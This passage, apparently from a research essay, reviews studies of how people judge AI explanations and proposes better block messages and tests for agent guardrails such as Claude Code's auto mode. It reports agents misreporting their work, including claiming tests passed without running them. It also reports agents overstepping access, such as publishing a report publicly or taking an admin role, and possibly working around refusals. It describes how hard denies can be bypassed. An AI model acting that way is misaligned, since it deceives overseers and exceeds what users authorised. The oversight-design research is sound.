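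In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues tested three of these analysts, using explanations from three widely used methods. Each method lists the six details of a payment that most affected its score, with those that raised it in red and those that lowered it in green. The lists give reasons for the verdict but don't prove whether the payment is fraudulent.

The analysts decided 62% of cases correctly when they saw only the payment details. When they also saw the model's score, they were faster but got only 51% right. Adding explanations brought accuracy back up to 57–60%, though the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. The researchers had also raised the share of fraud to half, which may have misled analysts used to seeing far less.

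Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), with the same three analysts, the real fraud rate of 15% and 500 payments in each condition. This time the analysts could also escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Some payments came with sham explanations that listed either random details or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. To measure lost revenue, the researchers counted an approved fraud as a loss of three times the payment's value and a wrongly declined payment as 0.8 times its value.

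| What the analysts saw | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Revenue lost | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment details only | 49% | 19% | 9.5% | 79 seconds |
| Details and score | 49% | 12% | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
| Details, score and a real explanation (three methods) | 38–41% | 8–12% | 9.7–11.6% | 58–67 seconds |
| Details, score and random factors | 39% | 10% | 9.0% | 56 seconds |
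| Details, score and irrelevant factors | 30% | 10% | 9.7% | 62 seconds |

This time the score helped the analysts decide faster and decline fewer legitimate payments, and they caught as much fraud as before. Explanations again slowed them down without measurably improving their decisions, and the sham explanations did about as well as the real ones.

The analysts could tell that the sham explanations were poor. They rated the information much lower and felt less confident, but they didn't escalate more payments. With real explanations, they said they were sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% when they saw only the details and score. A reviewer's satisfaction with an explanation is therefore weak evidence that it helps.

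The fall in fraud caught, from 49% to about 40%, was not statistically significant. If it was real, the content of the explanations probably didn't cause it, because the analysts' catch rate fell at least as much with sham explanations. The analysts went through the stages in a fixed order, so they may have become more willing to approve payments over time. Such a drift would be harmful in reviews of agent actions. If each missed fraud cost 50 times as much as a wrongly declined payment, the total loss would be about a fifth higher with real explanations than with the score alone.

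Approving every payment would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. But assuming all payments were the same size, it would have lost about 13% of revenue by the researchers' measure, so the analysts' reviews had some value.

Three analysts are too few to show how most professionals would respond, and a list of factors is only one kind of explanation. In interviews afterwards, the analysts suggested that explanations could point them to the relevant parts of the page, so they wouldn't have to scan the whole transaction. That would make checking easier, as Vasconcelos and colleagues recommend, whereas the panel in the experiment gave the analysts one more thing to read.

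### Explanations from language models

Language models can explain a verdict in fluent sentences, which people may find easier to follow and to believe than a list of factors. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked facts in AI outputs at Google DeepMind's request, with help from an AI assistant.

Showing people the assistant's explanation, confidence and verdict led them to rely on the assistant too much, while showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

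*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports much the same from an experiment in which people checked AI-generated answers against a document. Each person had the full document, a tool that retrieved relevant passages, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with retrieved passages worked faster than those with the full document and did comparable work. People with explanations were also quick, but they trusted the model too much and were less accurate. Long answers seemed to make this worse.

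Evidence can make a model's answer more convincing even when the answer is wrong. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians usually gave up their own correct answer when the model's wrong one came with a citation that seemed to support it. When the model was right, the same kind of support raised the share of physicians who corrected their own mistake from 34% to 77%. The useful evidence for a reviewer is therefore a record that would look different if the action were harmful, such as the cluster's record of who owns the job.

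The best result for written explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which again used LSAT questions. People who saw only a model's answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw a language model's explanations got 72.5%, above the 60% that the model got alone. The explanations group accepted more of the model's correct answers (89% against 62.5%) and more often found the right answer when the model was wrong (47.5% against 27.5%).

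Persuasion alone can't explain why people overcame more wrong answers when they saw explanations, because it would have made them overcome fewer. An LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument about it, so people may have used the explanations to check the answers. Even with explanations, they failed to overcome more than half of the wrong answers. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because the published percentages are consistent with groups of only 20 people answering ten questions each. Bansal and colleagues found no such benefit on LSAT questions, perhaps because a person wrote the arguments for wrong answers in their study, and a language model's arguments may have had more visible flaws.

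In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with an AI, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. The style of explanation seems to matter less, since *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

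A guardrail could also state how confident it is. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reviews earlier research suggesting that people rely less on a language model when it conveys uncertainty. But in the LSAT experiment from 2026, people who saw the model's probabilities were only about as accurate overall as those who saw just its answers. They overcame more wrong answers (35% against 27.5%) but accepted fewer correct ones (55% against 62.5%).

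A tested probability that a particular blocked action is harmful could help a reviewer, who could start from that figure instead of the average for all blocks. The severity score from Claude Code's classifier is not such a probability, because deleting a production database is severe even if the user has plainly asked for it.

### One-sided and two-sided arguments

An AI that argues for only one answer can make people's judgments less accurate than if they had no advice. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, then either consulted a single AI adviser or followed a debate between two AIs. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after one-sided advice. The one-sided advice also tended to make people more confident, whether or not they were right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes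 earlier research in which judges agreed more with stronger one-sided advisers and became less accurate as a result. If the same holds for agents, reviewers may find it harder to recognise mistaken actions as agents get better at writing.

In Claude Code's auto mode, the user can read the agent's argument for a blocked action but usually gets no reasons from the guardrail, which is close to getting one-sided advice in favour of overriding the block. Codex's Auto-review gives reasons, so the user gets a more balanced view. Nobody has tested whether this leads to better override decisions.

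Two-sided arguments can also mislead people. In some debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater used an argument designed to exploit a common bias. People sided with that debater in 121 of 196 cases (62%), when about half would be expected if the bias had no effect. In a mystery about a diamond necklace, people who relied on physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases, and the others in 4 of 16. People chose for themselves what to rely on, so relying on physical evidence may not have caused the whole difference.

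Testing explanations on language models acting as reviewers would be much cheaper than recruiting people, but the results may not hold for human reviewers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy as a judge was no different after a debate than after one-sided advice. A test on that model would therefore have missed the benefit that people can get from debate.

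### The agent's account of its own work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work in Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first study, people used the ordinary display, a long record of the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it could not find, and only three of the six people noticed.

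The second study compared three shorter displays of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's process, a written summary linked its statements to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

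People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. A sensible process is weak evidence because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still pick the wrong target. In the cluster example, listing the jobs, finding the one with the closest name and deleting that job looks like a reasonable series of steps.

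The third study compared the ordinary display with a new one, a fuller version of the specification linked to the agent's record. People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the old one. Judging by the published averages, they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. They caught errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, although with so few people this difference could be chance. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6).

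The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own record, which may help explain the extra confidence. If the agent had wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick that looked like independent evidence but only repeated the agent's claim. A block message would have the same flaw if it took the job's owner from the agent's description instead of the cluster's records.

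Agents' reports also leave out most of what the agents did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions in 5,115 real sessions. The average report referred to about one action in eleven. When an agent had departed from its original plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than what it had done. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but according to its log it had searched the test files and never run them.

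The researchers also had a language model check the reports' claims against the logs. In a sample of 99 claims, it accepted 67%, whereas a person reading the same logs accepted 36%. A second model may therefore be too lenient to be a reliable check on an agent's account. These reports described finished work, and an agent's justification for a single blocked command might be more complete. The study didn't include human reviewers as participants, so it doesn't show how often such reports mislead them.

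Anthropic's automated reviewer, a classifier, did worse on a test set of 52 real cases of overreach when it also read the agent's messages and tool outputs. Anthropic suspects that the classifier does better without them because it has less text to read and is less influenced by how the agent presents its actions. For example, an agent might write that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier.

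This is only suggestive evidence about people. Anthropic doesn't report how much worse the classifier did, and with 52 cases a few decisions could account for the drop. Anthropic also describes adding the messages and the tool output together, so the messages may not have been the cause. Unlike the classifier, a user can compare the agent's account with what they meant and open the cluster's records. For a person, the tool output may contain the deciding fact, such as who owns the job. But people are likely to skim a long transcript, and the agent's summary is the easiest part to read.

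### Adding facts to the approval prompt

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) provides the most direct evidence available because it tested explanations on people approving agent actions. Participants saw one of four displays, ranging from a conventional prompt to a fuller one designed around the action's consequences. One intermediate display was a chronological log with the same facts as the fullest display.

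People approved 55% of unsafe requests with the conventional prompt, 32.5% with the log and 24% with the fullest display, so most of the improvement came from adding facts. The layout may also have helped. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the fullest display than with the log, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Approvals of legitimate requests fell slightly, from 92% with the conventional prompt to 86% with the fullest display.

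Suppose people made the same decisions about 100 blocked actions, 17 of them harmful. As before, a wrong denial counts as 1 unit of loss and a wrong release as either 5 or 50.

| Display | Wrong releases | Wrong denials | Loss if a wrong release costs 5 | Loss if a wrong release costs 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional prompt | 9.4 | 6.9 | 54 | 474 |
| Chronological log | 5.5 | 10.4 | 38 | 287 |
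| Fullest display | 4.1 | 11.8 | 32 | 217 |
| None (deny everything) | 0 | 83 | 83 | 83 |

The added facts substantially reduce the loss whether a wrong release is counted as five or 50 times as bad as a wrong denial. At five times, people with any of the displays do better than if they had denied every request. At 50 times, even people with the fullest display incur more than twice the loss they would have by denying every request. However, participants were answering requests for approval, and people who knew that a guardrail had already blocked the action might release fewer harmful actions with every display.

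## What a block message should say and which answers it should allow

Even with the most detailed display, reviewers release some actions that should stay blocked, so a designer might try making release harder. Randomised trials in hospitals and clinics show what can happen when designers do this. There is better evidence on which answers to offer than on how to word the message.

### Making release harder

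The mildest step is to require a response. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, randomised 1,963 hospital clinicians to one of two alerts about ordering the blood thinner warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen. One group got a commercial alert that needed no reply. The other had to give a "reason for override", according to Veeva's *Warfarin and non steroidal anti inflammatory drugs NSAID customized alert*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. Clinicians dropped the order after 25% of the alerts that required a reply (114 of 464) and 28% of those that did not (154 of 560).

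The adjusted odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the demanding alert, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 2.16, so a moderate benefit is possible. Fatigue from this alert can't explain the result, because it appeared only about once for every two clinicians in 16 months. A text box for the override reason gives a reviewer no new facts, and in override logs, people often fill it with promises or nonsense.

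In a second trial, at two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia, Strom, Schinnar and Aberra (2010) tested something close to a ban on orders that combined warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that raises the risk of severe bleeding in patients on warfarin (*Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*). Clinicians saw a pop-up message that the system could not process the order because of a significant potential interaction, according to HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations*. With this alert, clinicians did not repeat the order within ten minutes in 111 of 194 cases (57%), compared with 20 of 148 (14%) under standard practice.

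The researchers ended the trial early because the hard stop had delayed treatment that four patients needed immediately, the antibiotic for two and warfarin for the other two. If clinicians facing the hard stop had behaved like the control group, they would have dropped about 26 orders instead of 111, so the alert changed roughly 85 orders and caused one important delay for every 21 of them. Whether the delays outweighed the benefit depends on how many of the 85 orders would have led to a serious bleed, and a count of orders doesn't measure that. Some clinicians may also have repeated the order after the ten minutes were up.

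The trial suggests that mistaken blocks on agent actions can also need urgent correction. A user whose running job is writing corrupt data to a shared disk is in a similar position to those four patients and needs a quick way past a mistaken block.

Making reasons public seems to work better than just collecting them. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) studied visits for illnesses that antibiotics don't help, such as acute bronchitis, at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles over 18 months. In some practices, a clinician who ordered an antibiotic was asked to type a justification that colleagues could read in the patient's record. If the clinician typed nothing, the record noted that no justification was given. Prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits in these practices and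 from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control group, so the drop was about 7 percentage points larger with the justification measure (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1).

The effect faded when the prompts stopped. Over the next 12 months, prescribing rose from 6% to 10% in the justification group while it fell from 14% to 12% among controls, according to the USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy institute. Another intervention in the trial, which compared clinicians with their peers, had a more lasting effect, perhaps because it didn't rely on prompts in the records software.

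The trial had no private justifications to compare against, so it doesn't isolate the effect of an audience. It also covered only visits where an antibiotic was the wrong choice, so it can't show whether justifications also discourage good prescriptions. A similar effect on reviewers would matter because 83 out of 100 blocked actions in the worked example are harmless. A team might reasonably require a visible reason when a wrong release would hurt someone else, though a user working alone has nobody to show it to. For the cluster job, the software could send the reason to the job's owner, who has the most to lose.

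All of these measures are meant to reduce releases, but they don't help the reviewer see which releases are wrong. Malone, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Drug-Drug Interaction Clinical Decision Support Conference Series*, recommend instead that clinicians choose from a list of actions on the screen and resolve an alert in as few steps as possible. For a blocked agent action, any extra effort should probably go into finding the missing fact. Releasing and denying should then take one step each, with neither preselected.

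### Actions that a reviewer cannot release

For some actions, the best design may be to offer no release at all. Claude Code has several strengths of block in auto mode, which Anthropic describes as follows:

| Type of rule | How Claude Code applies it | What gets past it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission deny rule | Checks the action against a fixed pattern, before the classifier | Nothing the user says; someone has to change the rule |
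| Hard deny | The classifier compares the action with a written description | Leaving auto mode, or running the command by hand |
| Soft deny | The classifier compares the action with a written description | A specific request from the user, or a written exception |

The built-in hard deny covers sending private data to outside destinations. Organisations can add other hard denies, such as a ban on giving code to outside review services. They can also remove the built-in rule by accident if their custom list omits the line that imports the defaults.

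An incident at Anthropic shows why this category exists. The company reports that after an upload to an internal drive failed, an agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Nobody can reliably take back a published document, so a release button would mostly give the reviewer a chance to make a permanent mistake.

Malone and colleagues suggest reserving "contraindicated", the medical equivalent of a hard block, for drug pairs where nobody has identified a situation in which the benefit outweighs the risk. The pair in the Philadelphia trial does not meet that standard, since some patients needed both drugs. Sending code outside a company does not meet it either, because people sometimes have good reasons to do so. Claude Code's hard deny is tolerable mainly because a user with a good reason can run the command in their own terminal within seconds. Someone reviewing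 a queue may have no access to the machine, which would make the block final for them.

A user can get past a hard deny in two ways. Running the command by hand lets one action through, while leaving auto mode turns off the classifier for everything that follows. A user who switches to the mode that bypasses permissions also loses nearly all other checks. A message about a hard deny should therefore give the exact command and suggest running it by hand, so that a user in a hurry doesn't leave auto mode just to run it.

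A hard deny also works only if the classifier recognises the action. Anthropic reports that, in an early test, the full pipeline missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. For an action that must never run, a permission deny rule is more reliable if someone can describe the action as a pattern.

### "Not this action" and "not this approach"

An agent usually keeps working after a denial, so it matters what the denial covers. Suppose the user refuses to let the agent cancel job 48213. The agent might try to cancel the job with the next closest name, which is a new guess at what the user meant. Or it might kill the job's processes directly, which would cancel the same job another way. Claude Code tells the agent not to work around a block, but the agent still has to judge what counts as a workaround.

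One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent stopped asking but carried on, and the practitioner felt it had found a way around the refusals. It may have found a legitimate alternative, but the practitioner couldn't tell because nothing recorded what the refusals were meant to rule out. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users distinguish denying one action from ruling out a whole approach.

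Two of Anthropic's internal incidents show why users need more than one way to deny an action. In the first, the agent tried to publish a report on a public site. A user who blocks that almost certainly wants to rule out every other public site too. In the second, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. That user would want the agent to try again with a narrower role, and a ban on granting access would prevent the task they had asked for.

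Claude Code already lets users rule out an approach, but each method has a weakness. A user can write "don't push until I review", and the classifier will block pushes until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent decides that the condition has been met. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so the restriction can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation, as Anthropic warns. A permission deny rule lasts, but it matches the form of a command, so a ban on one cancellation command would not cover every other way of stopping a job.

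A "not this approach" answer would ideally combine the meaning of the first method with the permanence of the second. The software could store the user's sentence outside the conversation, apply it for the rest of the session and list it where the user can withdraw it. The user would need to word the sentence carefully, since "do not cancel any jobs" would also stop the agent from cancelling jobs it had started itself. No experiment has tested whether such an answer prevents harm, and Salerno and colleagues base the suggestion largely on that one interview.

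A third-party reviewer also needs to be able to ask the user, and someone has to decide what happens if the user doesn't answer. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to another reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default, typically blocking. Blocking is sensible for most deletions, but it is not the safe default for the job that is corrupting a shared disk, so the message should show what will happen when time runs out.

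The message should not offer "always allow" beside "allow once", because a reviewer who has checked one job has learned nothing about the next. The same guidance allows standing permissions for routine operations if each is limited to a specific command or resource. For riskier operations, it recommends either ruling out standing permissions or asking for confirmation again at intervals.

### A message for "cancel my job"

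In medicine, a panel of 24 experts agreed on seven elements that a drug interaction alert should contain: the drugs involved, the seriousness of the interaction, its consequences for the patient, its mechanism, the facts that change the risk, the recommended action and the evidence. The panel met 12 times online and twice in person, and Payne, Hines and colleagues (2015) report its advice in *Recommendations to improve the usability of drug-drug interaction clinical decision support alerts*. The list is informed opinion and has not been tested. The experts found few studies on the design of drug warnings, and Malone and colleagues, who ran the project, call for formal tests of prototypes.

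The table compares a poor message with a fuller one. The poor message combines Claude Code's real notice with a description an agent might write for the list of denials. The fuller message uses invented details and is for a user with two similar jobs running. "Experiment" means that people made better decisions with something similar, "medicine" means that the experts recommend an equivalent for drug alerts, and "inferred" means that the case rests on argument.

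| Part | Poor message | Fuller message | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact target | "bash denied by auto mode" | Blocked: cancel job 48213, "eval-large-2", on the shared cluster. Command: `scancel 48213` | Medicine |
| Effect | None given | The job stops at once. It has run for 31 hours. | Experiment |
| Whether anyone can undo it | None given | No. You could restart from the copy saved 2 hours ago and would lose the work since then. | Inferred |
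| The user's own words | "Cancel the user's job" | You wrote "cancel my job" and did not name one. The agent chose 48213. | Inferred |
| Rule that matched | "Blocked by classifier" | Deletes something that the agent did not create in this session and you did not name. | Medicine |
| Relevant records | None given | The cluster lists you as the owner of 48213 and of 48207, "eval-large". | Experiment |
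| Unresolved fact and how to check it | None given | Which of the two did you mean? Compare their numbers with the one you received when you submitted the job. | Experiment |
| What happens if you deny | None given | Both jobs keep running. The agent continues with the rest of the task. | Inferred |
| Answers | "/permissions" | Cancel 48213 once / Cancel 48207 instead / Keep both running / Cancel no job unless I name it | Inferred |

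The experimental support is less direct than the label suggests. In the experiment with four approval displays, people approved far fewer unsafe requests when the prompt contained more facts, but the richer displays added several facts at once, so we can't tell which ones helped. A plain account of the effect is not enough alone, because Yan's participants had one and still approved 40% of the overreach. The case for the records and the check comes from studies in which people did better with evidence they could verify, but none of those studies involved blocked actions.

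The seven medical elements include nothing equivalent to the user's words or the result of a denial. A prescriber needs neither because they wrote the order. Quoting the user's words lets the agent's user check what they authorised. The software should copy the quotation from the conversation, because if the agent supplied it, the user would see the agent's interpretation of the request presented as the request itself.

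The software should also get the owner's name directly from the cluster. If it can't, the line should read "owner not checked" and give the command to check, because a reader could easily take a missing line to mean that there was no problem. *A Minimal Information Model for Potential Drug-Drug Interactions* similarly recommends that editors of drug databases write "unknown" if nobody knows how often an interaction causes harm.

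The line about the rule could do more than name it, because some of Anthropic's rules already specify what would lift the block. The rule against overwriting a branch's history requires the user to name both the operation and its target. Another rule blocks certain sweeping deletions when the classifier can't tell which folder a command refers to, and the block clears if the user names the exact path or the agent repeats the command with the path written out. A message that read "to allow this, name the job" would turn the rule into an instruction. (Some versions of the classifier write a short explanation, which Anthropic advises users to treat as a hint about what the classifier was missing.)

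The fuller message leaves out one of the seven elements, a severity label such as "serious" or "critical". The experts want this label so that clinicians can pick out the worst interactions. It would add little for this deletion, because losing 31 hours' work is just as serious whether or not the user wants the deletion. A reviewer with a long queue might still use the label to decide what to read first.

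Claude Code also blocks an action when the classifier is unavailable or returns no usable verdict, and in some of these cases the user gets neither a notice nor an entry in the list of denials. Such a block is not evidence that the action is harmful, so the reviewer should start from the base rate of harmful actions, as with a routine prompt. The message's first line should read "not checked" instead of "blocked as unsafe".

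The table has nine lines, but Payne and colleagues recommend minimal text. Malone and colleagues suggest putting the most critical information first and the background behind a link. For this block, the first screen could show the target, the user's words, the unresolved fact and the answers. It should also show the full command, because reviewers can easily skip a command they have to expand. AWS advises giving reviewers the agent's reasoning as well, and treats describing only the action as a common mistake. Reviewers do need more than the action, but the agent's reasoning would be safer below the records than above them.

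Malone and colleagues would show every profession the same alert content and change only the presentation. A third-party reviewer could likewise see the same facts, with "ask the user" as the first answer. An organisation can create such messages without waiting for Anthropic to write them. Claude Code can pass the exact input of a denied action to other software, which could look up the job and build the message.

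The fuller message also shouldn't interrupt the user after every block. The experts would interrupt a clinician only for the most serious interactions and make other alerts available on demand. If the agent finds an acceptable alternative, the user has nothing to decide. Here it can't, because only the user knows which job to cancel.

### Whether to show how often the rule is right

The last of the seven elements is evidence. For a guardrail, the closest equivalent is the share of a rule's past blocks that were correct. Clinicians interviewed for *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* wanted similar information about how likely harm was. One objected to the label "major" by asking, "it's major for who? For how many people?"

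The record of how often past blocks were right could change a reviewer's decision. In the earlier example based on the test by Ji and colleagues, a fact 20 times more likely if the action is safe than if it is harmful was not enough to justify releasing a job cancellation. For a service restart, where blocks were rarely right, the same fact would lower the chance of harm from 7% to 0.4%, below the 2% threshold. Because the test had so few cases, the true share of blocks that were right could be anywhere from about 50% to 86% for cancellations and from 1% to 31% for restarts.

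A company can't get better figures from its log of releases. Payne and colleagues consider override rates a limited measure of how well alerts work. If the software also counted every release as a mistaken block, careless releases would make the rule look worse, and its poor record would encourage more releases. Someone would have to check a random sample of blocks, including those that users left in place. The result might not apply to another company, where the base rate could be very different.

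Even an accurate record of how often a block has been wrong could do harm. Many people would probably read "wrong 90% of the time" as permission to release the action, much as students in the alarm experiments ignored alarms they knew were mostly false. That would be a mistake when a wrong release would cause serious damage.

A block message should probably show the rule's record only if it comes from an audit, and should include the number of cases, as in "an audit of 60 blocks under this rule found 42 correct". The record should come after the unresolved fact, so that the reviewer looks at this job before thinking about the average one. Without an audit, the message can list the record as unknown. It would take an experiment to find out whether showing the record helps at all.

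### How to test the message

Strom and colleagues concluded from their first trial that hospitals cannot assume a new alert will improve prescribing. The fuller block message needs to be tested for the same reason. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers is a useful template, but a test of block messages must also give participants information that only they know.

Each participant could submit two jobs to a simulated cluster, then ask the agent to cancel one of them. The agent would sometimes pick the right job, sometimes the participant's other job and sometimes a colleague's, and the guardrail would block every attempt. Participants would earn a bonus for finishing the task and lose more for cancelling the wrong job. The researchers would randomise each person to one version of the message:

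- the poor message
- the fuller message
- the fuller message without the records, the unresolved fact and the check
- the fuller message with the rule's record added

Comparing the second and third versions would show whether the facts to check matter or whether a longer message simply makes people more careful.

Researchers should test every version of the message on both harmful and harmless actions, because a message that frightened people into denying everything would look perfect if tested only on harmful ones. For each version, they should report the share of harmful actions that people released, the share of harmless actions that people kept blocked, and how long people took. They should also count non-responses separately from deliberate denials.

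The number of participants depends mainly on wrong releases. Suppose people release 40% of harmful actions with the poor message, and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 30%. With p₁ and p₂ for the two rates and p̄ for their average, the number of independent decisions on harmful actions that each version needs is:

n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1−p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

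The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With rates of 0.40 and 0.30, n is about 356. If each person reviewed six blocked actions, one of them harmful (close to the 17% in the worked example), each version would need 356 people, or 1,424 for all four. Each version would then have 1,780 decisions on harmless actions, enough to measure wrong denials fairly precisely. The researchers should name one main comparison in advance, because testing every pair of versions would require a stricter standard and more people.

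If each person makes several decisions on harmful actions, the study needs fewer people but more decisions in total, because a careless reviewer tends to be careless every time. The total grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of such decisions per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's decisions. With six each and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2, so each version would need 712 decisions from 119 people. But if only 17% of blocked actions were harmful, each person would have to review about 35 blocked actions to see six harmful ones. Most users would see far fewer in a day, and some participants would probably stop reading the messages.

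The plan would also change if reviewers started with a lower override rate. The medical students who prescribed with alerts overrode only 8% of the correct ones. If reviewers of blocked actions were that cautious, detecting a fall from 8% to 4% would take about 550 independent decisions per version, and wrong denials might be the more important result.

The researchers would then have to weigh wrong releases against wrong denials. If 17 of 100 blocked actions are harmful, reducing the share of those that people release from 40% to 30% would prevent 1.7 wrong releases. If a wrong release is five times as bad as a wrong denial, the benefit disappears once the message makes people deny about 10 percentage points more of the harmless actions. If it is 50 times as bad, the reduction would be worthwhile even if people denied every harmless action.

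The same test could include third-party reviewers, who would see the actions without having submitted the jobs and could choose to ask the user.

An experiment of an hour or so can't show whether people still read the message after a month. To find out, a company would have to randomise the message in its product and follow up a sample of releases and denials. It should also decide beforehand how much harm from delayed actions would end the trial, since four delays were enough to end the one in Philadelphia.
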